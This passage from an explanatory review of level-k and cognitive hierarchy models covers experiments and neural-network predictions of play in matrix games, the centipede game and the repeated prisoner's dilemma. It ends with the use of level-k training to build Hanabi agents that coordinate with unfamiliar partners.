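| Maxmin | The one with the highest worst-case payoff | Z (43) |
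| Max symmetric | The one that pays most if the other player does the same | Z (53) |
| Fairness | Any that can lead to the smallest gap between the players' payoffs | No preference |

Each rule has a weight, and the rest of the weight, w₀, goes to random choice. The probability that level 0 chooses action a is proportional to

w₀ + Σ w_r f_r(a),

where the sum runs over the rules. For each rule r, f_r(a) is positive if the rule recommends a and zero otherwise. A rule that recommends every action equally drops out for that game.

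Fairness had by far the largest weight, followed by maxmax, and the other two rules had small weights. Nearly half of the weight remained on random choice. Fairness has no effect in symmetric games, because two players who choose the same action earn the same amount, so every action can lead to equal payoffs. Max symmetric is defined only for symmetric games, so the two rules never affect the same game, and fairness can have a large weight even though it has no effect in many games.

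The level-k model, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy and the version with quantal response all predicted new games much better with these four rules. The first two improved most and predicted almost as well as the third. Adding either of the two remaining rules (minimising the largest possible regret and maximising the players' joint payoff) improved the fit but worsened the predictions.

The rules also suggest why people might choose Z, since two of them lead to it and neither involves looking for an equilibrium. This only partly explains the 63%, because maxmax leads to Y and has more weight than either of the rules that lead to Z.

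A better definition of level 0 also changes the estimated levels. With the four rules, the estimates moved about 20% of the population from levels above 3 to level 1. Wright and Leyton-Brown think that high levels may have made up for a poor starting point in models with a random level 0. They also tried a version that uses how good each action is under each rule, as well as which action is best. It predicted slightly better still, but it put 65% of people at level 0, where they never consider how the other player will reason.

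*A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2018) defines behaviour as strategic, roughly, if it is a quantal response to a prediction about the other player, and the prediction takes into account whether that player has an action that is far better than the rest in every case. The paper proves that none of the payoff rules can be written in this form, which answers the possible objection that the rules themselves involve strategic thinking.

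### Learning from the games that models miss

Researchers can also improve the models by using a flexible algorithm to find patterns that the models miss. Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang did this in *Predicting and understanding initial play* (2019). They trained an algorithm on past experiments and examined the games in which it predicted play correctly and the economic models didn't. This led them to add risk aversion to the level-1 model, which improved its predictions. They then used an algorithm to design new games and had people play them online. The best predictions came from a decision tree that chose between two economic models for each game.

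Jason Hartford, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown had gone further in 2016 with GameNet, a neural network that learns level 0 from data. Its first part turns the payoff table into a prediction of level-0 behaviour, and its second part adds rounds of strategic response. Reordering a game's actions reorders the predictions in the same way, so the network doesn't have to learn that the order is irrelevant. GameNet became the most accurate model of its kind, but its level 0 was very hard to interpret.

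### Zhu and colleagues' 2,416 games

Neural networks need a lot of data, and 142 games aren't many. So for *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues had a program create 1,208 games with two players and two actions each. Each game gives each player a decision problem, for a total of 2,416. The payoffs were whole numbers from 1 to 50, and the games covered 142 combinations of the ways the two players can rank their payoffs. Zhu and colleagues limited the number of games in which a player has a dominant action, because such games would otherwise have made up most of the set.

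Of the 4,900 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, 4,673 finished. Each made 20 choices, with a new opponent every time and no feedback, for a total of 93,460 choices. Participants received $2 plus their points from one randomly chosen game, at one cent per point.

Zhu and colleagues judged each model by its completeness. For squared error, this is

(error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − error of a neural network),

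where the network predicts choices directly from the payoffs, with no theory of how people reason. They averaged this with the same calculation for R², the share of the variation between games that a model explains. A completeness of 100% therefore means predicting as well as the network, which isn't necessarily perfect.

However, the network comes close to the best possible score. In a preprint with the same title, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) report a mean squared error of 0.0073 for the network and 0.0875 for random guessing. About 39 people faced each decision problem, and groups that small vary by chance, so even someone who knew the true probability of every choice would have an error of roughly 0.004.

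| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with noise, risk aversion and separate beliefs about the opponent's noise | 86% |
| Level 1, with own noise varying by game | 91% |
| Level 2, with own noise varying by game | 87% |
| Level 2, with own noise and beliefs about the opponent's noise varying by game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, with the mixture and both kinds of noise varying by game | 97% |

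All the models from the second row down include risk aversion. The preprint gives 24% for Nash equilibrium, based only on R². By squared error, equilibrium did worse than random guessing (0.1625 against 0.0875) because it so often predicts that everyone will choose the same action.

Zhu and colleagues let noise vary by game, using a second neural network to set the precision of people's choices from the payoffs. The rest of the model stayed the same. A level-2 player still expects a level-1 opponent and makes a quantal response, but that response may be precise in one game and close to random in another. Most of the improvement from 86% to 96% comes without changing how many steps of reasoning players take.

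The level-2 model's precision averaged 9.28 for people's own choices and 1.09 for the choices they expected from their opponents. People acted as if others were far more erratic than themselves. Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates for quantal level-k showed the same pattern.

The number of steps of reasoning made surprisingly little difference. In the preprint, level 2 reached 86% and level 3 was within half a point of it. A quantal response equilibrium adapted to include risk aversion and separate beliefs about the opponent's noise also reached 86%. When neural networks set the noise, the best version of quantal response equilibrium reached 95%, so a model can predict play in these games very well without counting steps. The games are a weak test of levels, though, because players at different levels often choose the same one of the two actions.

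### What makes a game difficult

Zhu and colleagues think noise varies because some games are harder than others. To find out what makes a game hard, they related the estimated noise to measurable features of the games, using a type of regression that drops weak predictors. They combined the remaining features into a complexity index, which anyone can calculate from a payoff table.

People's choices were less noisy if the game had an equilibrium that gave both players their highest possible payoffs. They were noisier if reaching an equilibrium took more steps of reasoning or if the player's payoffs varied more. Another feature, excess dissimilarity, measures how much the better action depends on what the opponent does. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, action A pays 17 and action B pays 34 if the opponent makes one choice, while A pays 30 and B pays 15 if the opponent makes the other.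 The payoffs differ by 17 in the first case and 15 in the second, or 16 on average, but the two actions' average payoffs differ by only 1, so the excess dissimilarity is 16 − 1 = 15. It would be 0 if one action were at least as good as the other in both cases.

The feature with the largest weight in the preprint is the player's own highest payoff minus the opponent's. It isn't obvious why having the larger possible prize should make a choice more difficult. Together, the features explain 33% of the variation in people's own estimated noise and 2% of the variation in their beliefs about the opponent's noise.

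The index comes from the same choices it is meant to explain, so Zhu and colleagues checked it against other signs of difficulty. People took longer over games with a higher index (a correlation of 0.21). In a second, preregistered experiment, 1,008 new participants played 500 new games and said after each choice how certain they were that it was their best decision. A higher index again went with longer response times (0.23) and with greater uncertainty (0.24). People's choices in complex games also responded less to differences in expected payoffs. These results support the index as a measure of difficulty, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in response times and stated uncertainty.

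Zhu and colleagues conclude that a game's difficulty affects how reliably people find their best response more than how well they predict others. The model comparison also suggests that difficulty changes noise more than depth of reasoning, since letting the mix of levels vary by game raises completeness only from 96% to 97%. In the preprint, a version that used a network to set the mix of levels, but did not include separate beliefs about the opponent's noise, reached only 85%.

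Noise and depth are hard to separate with these data, though. Suppose half the players are at level 1 and half at level 2, and the two levels choose different actions. The choices split evenly, as they would if everyone had guessed, and a model with a single level has to treat this as noise. The 97% model allows for mixtures, and its small gain suggests that they don't matter much. But a model that can adjust the noise freely may already account for most of what a change in the mix of levels would explain.

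The models predicted play in the second experiment well, even though none of them had been fitted to data from its games. According to the preprint, the level-1 model with fixed noise explained 76% of the variation in the 500 new games, the best level-2 model explained 89%, and the unrestricted network explained 92%.

However, the same program generated both the new games and the old ones. Every game had two actions per player and at least one equilibrium in which neither player randomises, which excludes games like matching pennies. All payoffs were gains, and the maximum bonus was 50 cents. The participants were all Americans with good records on a single website. Zhu and colleagues add that people outside the laboratory rarely know the exact payoffs or the other side's options.

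### Larger games

D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) tested neural networks on a more varied collection in *ElementaryNet*. They pooled 26,553 choices in 366 two-player games from twelve studies, including the ten that Wright and Leyton-Brown had used and 200 games from Fudenberg and Liang. Many of these games have three or more actions per player, so they distinguish between the levels better than Zhu and colleagues' games do.

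D'Eon and colleagues mainly wanted to check whether GameNet's level 0 is non-strategic, and they proved that it need not be. With suitable settings, the first part of the network can find the action that contains the opponent's highest possible payoff, select the player's own payoffs against that action, and make a quantal response to them. This is already a step of reasoning about another person, so we can't infer how many steps people take from the number of levels that GameNet adds afterwards.

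Their alternative, ElementaryNet, first combines the two players' payoffs in each outcome into a single number. This number can be the player's own payoff, the opponent's payoff, their sum or their difference. The network can then process these numbers in complicated ways, but it can't both predict the opponent's move from the opponent's payoffs and work out the best reply from the player's own payoffs. A mixture of such networks can still represent all the payoff rules described above.

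D'Eon and colleagues trained each model on 80% of the games, used 10% to choose its settings and tested it on the remaining 10%, repeating this 250 times. Without strategic levels, ElementaryNet predicted worse than a two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy model with a random level 0, so payoff rules alone aren't enough to explain these choices. Adding a single level of quantal response made ElementaryNet about as accurate as GameNet, even when it used only the four fixed combinations of payoffs.

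Adding a second or third level made ElementaryNet's predictions substantially worse. D'Eon and colleagues suspect that the extra levels let the network fit chance patterns in the training data, but say the result needs more study. A level-1 player in ElementaryNet responds to opponents who may already be aiming for the largest prize or the fairest outcome, whereas in the original models those opponents choose at random. The result therefore doesn't mean that people take at most one step in the original sense.

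## The centipede game and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the games described so far, players choose without seeing what the others have done. When they take turns, each can see the other's earlier moves and may learn from them how far the other reasons. A strategy also becomes a plan for every situation a player might face, so a model needs a rule for how level 0 chooses a whole plan.

### Taking or passing

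Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981, and its name comes from a later version with 100 stages. *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games* (Ho and Su, 2010) describes a version with four stages. Ann starts with a pot of $5. She can end the game by taking 80% of it and leaving Bob 20%, or she can pass. Each pass doubles the pot and gives the other player the same choice. If Bob passes at stage 4, the pot doubles once more and Ann gets 80% of it.

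The last two columns show how often games of this form ended at each stage in a 1992 experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey. In each round, 29 pairs played.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at stage 1 | $4 | $1 | 0% | 10% |
| Bob takes at stage 2 | $2 | $8 | 28% | 48% |
| Ann takes at stage 3 | $16 | $4 | 38% | 35% |
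| Bob takes at stage 4 | $8 | $32 | 24% | 3% |
| Nobody takes | $64 | $16 | 10% | 3% |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At stage 4, Bob should take $32 rather than pass and get $16. Ann can foresee this at stage 3, so she should take $16 rather than end up with $8. Bob should then take $8 at stage 2 rather than get $4, and Ann should take $4 at stage 1 rather than get $2. Ann takes immediately in every Nash equilibrium of the game, even though both players would earn more if they reached stage 3. According to Ho and Su, about 6% of people in such experiments take immediately.

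### Levels 0 to 4

Suppose level 0 takes or passes with equal probability at every stage. If a level-1 Ann passes at stage 3, she expects $8 or $64 with equal probability, or $36 on average, so she passes. She also passes at stage 1, where passing earns her $19 on average. A level-1 Bob takes at stage 4 but passes at stage 2, because he then expects $4 or $32 with equal probability, an average of $18, compared with $8 for taking. Players at higher levels likewise best respond to lower-level opponents.

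| Level | Ann's plan | Bob's plan | End of the game if both are at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never take | Take at stage 4 | Stage 4 |
| 2 | Take at stage 3 | Take at stage 4 | Stage 3 |
| 3 | Take at stage 3 | Take at stage 2 | Stage 2 |
| 4 | Take at stage 1 | Take at stage 2 | Stage 1 |

With each further level, two players of the same level stop one stage earlier, and at level 4 they reach the result of backward induction. The table would be the same if level 0 always passed.

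The first-round results fit this only roughly. Nobody took at stage 1, as one would expect if few people reach level 4. But 28% of games ended at stage 2. The only strategic players who take there are Bobs at level 3 or above, and most experiments find that fewer than 28% of people are at those levels. Random players would also take at stage 2, but they would take just as often at stage 1, where nobody did.

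### Learning about the other player during the game

The level-k model doesn't specify what a player should believe after an opponent does something unexpected. For example, a level-5 Bob is certain that Ann is at level 4 and will take at stage 1. If she passes, his belief is wrong, and the model doesn't provide another.

Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, avoid this by starting from the cognitive hierarchy beliefs g_k(h), which a level-k player updates by Bayes' rule after each of the opponent's moves:

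new probability of level h = g_k(h) × P(moves so far | h) / Σ_j g_k(j) × P(moves so far | j),

where the sum runs over all levels j below k. Level 0 chooses every action with some probability, so no move is ever impossible in the eyes of a strategic player.

Take a level-2 Ann with τ = 1.5, whose initial beliefs are again 0.4 for level 0 and 0.6 for level 1. A level-1 Bob always passes at stage 2, while a level-0 Bob passes half the time. After seeing him pass, she therefore gives level 0 a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and level 1 a weight of 0.6, or 25% and 75%. Only a level-0 Bob would pass again at stage 4, and he would do so half the time, so she expects another pass with a probability of 12.5%. Passing at stage 3 is then worth

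0.125 × $64 + 0.875 × $8 = $15,

and she takes the $16. With her original beliefs, passing would have been worth $19.20 and she would have passed.

Bob's pass makes Ann more cautious because it suggests that he is a strategic player, who will take at the last stage. In longer games, every pass halves the weight on level 0 again. A pass can also rule out high levels that would already have taken, and once a player has ruled out a level, no later move can bring it back. Lin and Palfrey acknowledge that this learning is extreme. Someone who makes a single strictly dominated move convinces every strategic opponent that they are at level 0, although the move may have been a slip. Allowing for noisy choices at every level would make the learning less extreme.

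With τ = 1.5, the model predicts that the five possible endings of the four-stage game, in the order of the first table, occur in 11%, 10%, 44%, 33% and 2% of games. It correctly predicts that most games end at stage 3 or 4, but it predicts far too few endings at stage 2. A strategic Bob of any level passes at stage 2 because he expects too many Anns to pass again.

In *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023), Schipper and Zhou have a level-k player assume that the opponent is at one level, the highest below k that fits the moves so far. The level-5 Bob who sees Ann pass would treat her as level 3, expect her to take at stage 3, and take at stage 2 himself. Schipper and Zhou suggest that this model suits new situations better than cognitive hierarchy does, because cognitive hierarchy players know the true proportions of the lower levels, which they may have had to learn from experience.

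### Choosing a plan in advance

Instead of having players move in turn, experimenters often ask them to say in advance when they would take, because this yields a decision from everyone, even if the game would have ended before their turn. The two procedures are equivalent in standard equilibrium theory but not in Lin and Palfrey's model, because its level-0 players behave differently under each.

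In the four-stage game, Bob has three plans: take at stage 2, take at stage 4, or never take. A level-0 Bob who picks a plan at random passes at stage 2 with probability two-thirds instead of one half, so his pass is weaker evidence against level 0. A level-2 Ann considering her move at stage 3 now gives level 0 a probability of 31%, and passing is worth about $16.60 instead of $15. She plans never to take, although she would have taken at stage 3 if she had played move by move.

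Lin and Palfrey prove a general version for centipede games in which each pass raises both possible payoffs by a fixed amount c and the player who takes always gets 1 more than the other. For c between 1/3 and 1, no level starts taking later in move-by-move play than with a plan chosen in advance, whatever the distribution of levels. A player gains 1 − c by taking first if the opponent is about to take, and 2c by waiting to take at their own next turn if the opponent is about to pass. The player should therefore take when the probability that the opponent will pass is below (1 − c)/(1 + c).

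The difference arises because experimenters count plans that lead to the same result as one plan. For example, they don't distinguish between Ann planning to take at stages 1 and 3 and planning to take at stage 1 but pass at stage 3, because stage 3 never arrives if she takes at stage 1. Battigalli shows in *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* that this difference disappears if players choose from the full list of plans. A level-0 Ann then has four plans, two of which begin by taking, so she takes at stage 1 half the time, as in move-by-move play.

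To test the prediction, Lin and Palfrey reanalysed an experiment by Bernardo García-Pola, Nagore Iriberri and Jaromír Kovářík that used four six-stage centipede games. Each of 352 people played one game move by move, and another 151 chose stopping points in advance. The model predicts that people will take earlier when playing move by move in three of the games, and makes no clear prediction for the other.

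| Pot | Predicted effect | Ended by stage 2, move by move | Ended by stage 2, plan in advance | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows exponentially | Earlier taking | 44% | 22% | 0.001 |
| Stays constant | Earlier taking | 89% | 72% | 0.003 |
| Rises and falls, version 1 | Unclear | 56% | 64% | 0.762 |
| Rises and falls, version 2 | Earlier taking | 82% | 68% | 0.084 |

The model correctly predicts the direction of the difference in all three games, though the evidence is weak in one. Lin and Palfrey didn't test whether it predicts the size of the differences, some of which are very large. In the game with a constant pot, 60% of first movers took at stage 1 when playing move by move, compared with 22% of those who planned ahead. The groups differed in more than the procedure, since those who planned ahead made choices for 16 games and the others for only one. Lin and Palfrey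 also note that two equilibrium models, including a version of quantal response equilibrium, predict that the procedure matters.

Experiments with the dirty-faces game also support the model. In this game, each player sees whether the other's face is dirty but has to work out the state of their own from what the other does. Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, found that the hierarchy with updating explained data from an earlier experiment better than the hierarchy without updating. Lin (2024) ran a new experiment with two strategically equivalent versions of the game, and people's behaviour differed between them as the model predicted.

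### Learning from one round to the next

In McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, people took earlier as they gained experience. The share of games that ended at stage 1 or 2 rose from 28% in the first round to 59% in the tenth. Ho and Su explain this with a "dynamic" level-k model, in which players choose a level and revise it between rounds. Each player begins with a guess about the level of other people, and these guesses follow a Poisson distribution across the population. The player gives the guess a weight of β, then adds 1 to the count of whatever level each opponent seems to use:

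belief that the next opponent is at level k = count for level k / sum of all counts.

With β = 2, for example, a player who first expects a level-1 opponent and then meets two level-2 opponents will think the two levels equally likely. The player then chooses the level that earns the most against this mixture. If opponents take earlier than expected, the player moves to a higher level and takes earlier too, so play approaches backward induction over time. The model also explains why people stay closer to backward induction in shorter games, since a player at any given level follows it at a larger share of the stages.

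Ho and Su assume that players don't learn within a round. They argue that if Bob expected Ann to take at once and saw her pass, he would infer that she was at a low level and be more likely to pass himself, which generally runs counter to the data. In Lin and Palfrey's model, updating can make Bob less likely to pass, because level 0 takes with probability one half and a pass is therefore also evidence against level 0. Whether learning during the game makes people more or less willing to pass thus depends on an assumption about level 0, as much of the analysis of hide-and-seek did.

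Ho and Su found that their model fitted the centipede data significantly better than backward induction or a level-k model without learning. *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (Ho and Su, 2013), the published version, reports that the model can also account for departures from backward induction in two bargaining experiments. But as in the Swedish lottery, higher levels in later rounds may just mean that people have noticed what others do.

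### Altruism and reputation

People might also pass because they care about the other player. Bob halves his own payoff by passing at stage 4, but raises Ann's from $8 to $64. In the first round, three of the ten second movers who reached stage 4 passed. No player at a strategic level would do this, so these people either were generous or made a mistake.

A few generous people can change how everyone else plays. If Ann thinks Bob may be an altruist who always passes, she has a selfish reason to pass early on, and Bob has a reason to pass to keep her thinking that. McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results this way, with altruists making up about 5% of the population. Reputation can't explain passing at stage 4, when there is nothing left to gain from it, but it can explain much of the passing before that.

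Ho and Su compared their model with one based on reputation and another in which players dislike unequal payoffs, and rejected both alternatives. García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík compared several explanations in *Non-equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (2020), and concluded that most players followed either level-k or quantal response logic, neither of which requires altruism.

Experiments with chess players suggest that beliefs about the opponent matter as well as ability. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that every grandmaster in their experiment ended the game at the first opportunity. In a later experiment by Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff, none of sixteen grandmasters did, though they could very likely follow the four-step argument for doing so.

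Lin and Palfrey show that reputation can also arise within the hierarchy, without any altruists. In their example, a chain store faces a series of possible competitors. A competitor who stays out earns 3 and leaves the store 10. If the competitor enters, the store can share the market, which gives both 4, or fight, which gives both 0. A level-2 competitor believes that only a level-0 store would ever fight, and that such a store fights half the time, so it stays out after seeing one fight. A level-3 store knows this and may fight early on to seem less rational than it is. It gives up 4 now to gain 6 from each level-2 competitor it scares away. With one competitor left to come, fighting is worthwhile if the store thinks that competitor is at level 2 with a probability above two-thirds.

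### Levels among whole strategies

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In a single round, every level above 0 defects, so defining levels separately for each round can't distinguish among them. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, instead define a level as a best response among strategies for the whole repeated game.

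The data came from 394 students at Purdue University, who played 25 repeated games with randomly chosen partners. After each round there was a 75% chance of another. If both players defected in a round, each earned 25 points. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session.

Purely selfish players can cooperate here. Suppose the other player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. A game lasts four rounds on average, so with a reward of 32, constant cooperation earns 4 × 32 = 128, while defecting from the start earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. With a reward of 48, cooperating earns 192 and defecting still earns 125. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, so equilibrium theory doesn't predict whether people will cooperate.

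At the start of each repeated game, students chose one of ten strategies, and the computer played it out round by round. They had practised against themselves and spent five minutes testing strategies against each other. In the first and last games, they also estimated what percentage of people would choose each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates. In the first game, they didn't know they would be asked for estimates until after they had chosen, so the request couldn't influence their choice.

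The table lists the strategies and the percentage of students at each level who chose them in the first game.

| Strategy | Level 1, reward 32 | Level 2, reward 32 | Level 1, reward 48 | Level 2, reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 27 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect once, then play grim | 29 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect once, then play tit-for-tat | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random each round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
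| Grim: cooperate until the other defects, then always defect | 5 | 0 | 17 | 11 |
| Lenient grim: the same, but only after two defections | 0 | 0 | 27 | 18 |
| Tit-for-tat: cooperate, then copy the other's last move | 8 | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| Two tits for a tat: punish each defection twice | 8 | 0 | 15 | 14 |
| Tit for two tats: punish only two defections in a row | 2 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 15 | 36 |

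Higher-level players cooperate less in the centipede game, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whether they do depends on the reward for mutual cooperation. Level 1 players expect all ten strategies to be equally common. When the reward is 32, the best replies to that mixture begin by defecting, so level 2 players expect defection and defect too. When the reward is 48, the best reply is lenient grim, so level 2 players expect their partners to cooperate and do the same.

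Gill and Rosokha assigned levels using both beliefs and choices. A level-1 student's estimates must be close to 10% for each strategy, and a level-2 student's must be close to some mixture of strategies that level 1 might choose. In both cases, the chosen strategy must be close to a best response to the student's own estimates. "Close" means losing no more than a certain share of the possible payoff. They chose the tolerance that placed the most students in exactly one level, which was 11.3% for the first game and 11.8% for the last.

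| Classification | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Fits both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Fits neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

When they assigned the students who fitted both levels to the one that better matched their beliefs, 41.6% were at level 1 and 27.7% at level 2 in the first game, compared with 28.9% and 37.1% in the last. (The table of strategies uses this broader classification.)

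Beliefs are essential for telling the levels apart. With a reward of 32, one student who always defected was sure that everyone else would too, which fits level 2. Another also always defected, but expected half of the others to play two tits for a tat, which fits neither level. But beliefs can also be ambiguous. In the first game, 187 students gave estimates that were close to uniform, and 56 of these belonged to a group whose typical member gave exactly 10% to every strategy. They may have expected random play, as level 1 does, or had no idea what to expect.

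Among students whose play fitted only one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of visual puzzles were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Students were also 22 percentage points more likely to be at level 2 in the last game than in the first. Both effects remained significant under other tolerances and when every student had to be assigned to one level or the other, although the effect of ability then fell to 4.5 points. The effect of experience may again come from seeing how other people play, since someone who has met many defectors will expect defection without reasoning about level 1.

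The strategy chosen at each level also depends on which strategies are on the list, since level 0 chooses among them at random. Gill and Rosokha mention another repeated prisoner's dilemma with only three strategies (always defect, grim and tit-for-tat), where only level 0 would always defect. In their own game with a reward of 32, always defecting is the most common choice at level 2.

The experiment offers little evidence on altruism. Kindness, as measured by a questionnaire, had no clear relationship with a student's level, but a kind person could be at either level. More than a third of level-2 students with a reward of 48 chose to always cooperate, even though a partner could exploit this strategy. This may not have been generosity, because they expected most partners to cooperate, and the strategy loses little against such partners.

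## Training an AI partner for the card game Hanabi

The experiments described so far used levels to explain how people play. Levels can also be used to train an AI agent, here a neural network that chooses moves in a game. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) did this in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, hoping to produce agents that cooperate well with partners they have never met.

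Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards. The team builds a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5 and scores a point for every card it adds, so the top score is 25.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. The team starts with eight hints and gets one back for each discard or successfully played 5. It loses one of its three lives each time a player plays a card out of order. A team that loses all three "bombs out", which ends the game, usually with a score of 0.

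### Private conventions

With so few hints, a team does better if each one conveys more than its literal content. If both players know that a colour hint means "play this card", the player who gets the hint can play the card without knowing its number.

Developers usually train Hanabi agents by self-play. An agent plays a huge number of games with a copy of itself and gradually shifts towards moves that lead to higher scores. The copies can use any code for what hints mean, however strange, because they share it. *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two agents from separate training runs that interpreted the same colour hint differently. One used it to mean "discard your first card", while the other took it to mean "play your second card". The paper's self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but only 2.52 in cross-play,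 where each agent plays with partners from other training runs.

Hu and colleagues used the term zero-shot coordination for the problem of finding a training method whose agents can cooperate when they first meet, without agreeing on conventions beforehand. They illustrated it with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. A pair trained together settles on one of the nine and scores 1. Two players from different pairs have probably settled on different levers, so they score about 0.11 on average. Strangers would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

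Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, prevents some conventions by shuffling labels during training. In Hanabi, it reshuffles the colours for every game, so one player's red may be the other player's blue, and a code that relies on particular colours fails. The programmer has to specify which labels are interchangeable. The method doesn't prevent other codes. Other-Play agents usually hint at a card's number to mean "play it", which works when they play with each other but not with partners who use colours for this.

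### Why start from random play

A hierarchy built on a random level 0 should limit private codes without anyone having to list the interchangeable labels. Suppose that, at the start of a game, a player learns that one of their cards is green. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so the card is playable with a probability of about 30%. A partner who moves at random would point out a green 4 as readily as a green 1, so the probability stays at 30%. If instead the partner gives this hint 90% of the time when the card is a 1 and 30% of the time when it isn't, Bayes' rule raises the probability to

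0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 56%.

A level-1 agent trains only with random partners, whose moves carry no hidden message, so it has to rely on the literal content of hints. It has no reason to give good hints, since a random partner won't use them. A level-2 agent trains with level 1, which does act on literal information, so it has a reason to give useful hints. Level 3 can then treat a hint as a sign that the card is worth playing. Conventions return one step at a time from a common starting point, so in principle, two developers who both start from random play should end up with compatible agents.

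The lever game shows why this may fail in practice. Against a random partner, the nine levers that pay 1 are equally good. Level 1 has to pick one arbitrarily and level 2 copies that choice, so two separately trained hierarchies will probably choose different levers. Ties cause the same problem in hide-and-seek.

Hu and colleagues tried both kinds of hierarchy in Hanabi before settling on Other-Play, and reported the failures in an appendix. Their cognitive hierarchy agents averaged no more than 2.5 points in cross-play at any of five levels. Their level-k agents did a little better but improved erratically, scoring 6.9 points at level 9 and 2.1 at level 10. Training five levels of the cognitive hierarchy took several days, while the self-play and Other-Play agents reached 23 points in self-play in less than 20 hours. In hindsight, Hu and colleagues found the poor results unsurprising, since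 both hierarchies would also fail in the lever game.

### Training the levels in sequence or together

Cui and colleagues returned to level-k and compared two ways of training five levels. In the sequential version, they trained level 1 for 24 hours, froze it, trained level 2 as a best response to the frozen agent, and so on. In the synchronous version, they trained all five levels at once for 24 hours. Each level sent its latest version to a central server after every 50 updates and fetched the latest version of the level below.

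They also trained a final agent alongside the synchronous levels, as a best response to a mixture of all of them. The mixture was about 37% level 5, 37% level 4, 18% level 3 and 6% level 2, with very little of levels 1 and 0. These shares follow a Poisson distribution counted down from the top level, instead of up from the bottom as in the cognitive hierarchy model.

The table gives average scores, with five training runs for each version of the hierarchy. Color Bot relies mainly on colour hints, and Rank Bot relies mainly on number hints. Clone Bot imitates human players. Off-belief learning is a rival method described below.

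| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Rank Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | – | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.00 |
| Level-k, sequential | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Level-k, synchronous | 22.29 | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
| Final agent | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |
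| Cognitive hierarchy, synchronous | 21.65 | 21.42 | 14.13 | 15.12 | 14.59 |

Training the levels together raised the cross-play score by 5 points, and the final agent scored another point higher. When paired with Clone Bot, the final agent scored almost twice as much as Other-Play did.

But even the sequential version averaged 17.17 in cross-play at level 5, far better than the 6.14 of the level-k agents from 2020. Cui and colleagues describe their sequential version as the same standard method, so most of the improvement must come from other changes, such as the network design or the training set-up. Their experiments don't show which of these mattered.

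### Why training together helps

Sequentially trained agents adapted too closely to one partner. A level-5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. For synchronously trained agents, the two averages were 23.47 and 23.16.

The same problem appears in how often the agents bombed out, or lost all their lives. With their own level-4 partners, both kinds of agent bombed out in 0.4% of games. With unfamiliar level-4 partners, the sequential agents did so in 19.8% of games and the synchronous ones in 0.6%. The sequential figure varied greatly between runs, with an uncertainty of 18 points. In over 90% of the games that ended this way, the agent's estimates favoured playing a card that would lose the game over safe discards and hints. Cui and colleagues take such absurd estimates as a sign that the agent was in situations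 it had never met in training.

They give two reasons why synchronous training prevents this. Every level starts out close to random and becomes more predictable as it learns, so the level above trains with a series of different partners and encounters a wider range of situations. The changing partners also make it harder to build a private code, since the meaning of a hint may change during training. To check this, they trained a separate network to infer hidden cards from a level-1 agent's moves. The network made larger errors when the moves came from many stages of the agent's training (1.70 on a standard measure) than when they all came from the finished agent (1.58).

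This test supports their explanation, but it doesn't show how much each effect contributes. Varied partners can help even without a hierarchy. In one of the 2020 experiments, Hu and colleagues trained two separate groups of four agents, pairing the agents within each group at random. Agents from different groups averaged about 20 points together. That score makes the group training look better than it was, because the agents were more alike than in the other 2020 tests. They played well together mainly because they seldom used colour hints, which each group interpreted differently.

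### Why the cognitive hierarchy did worse

Cui and colleagues also trained a cognitive hierarchy synchronously, again with five levels.

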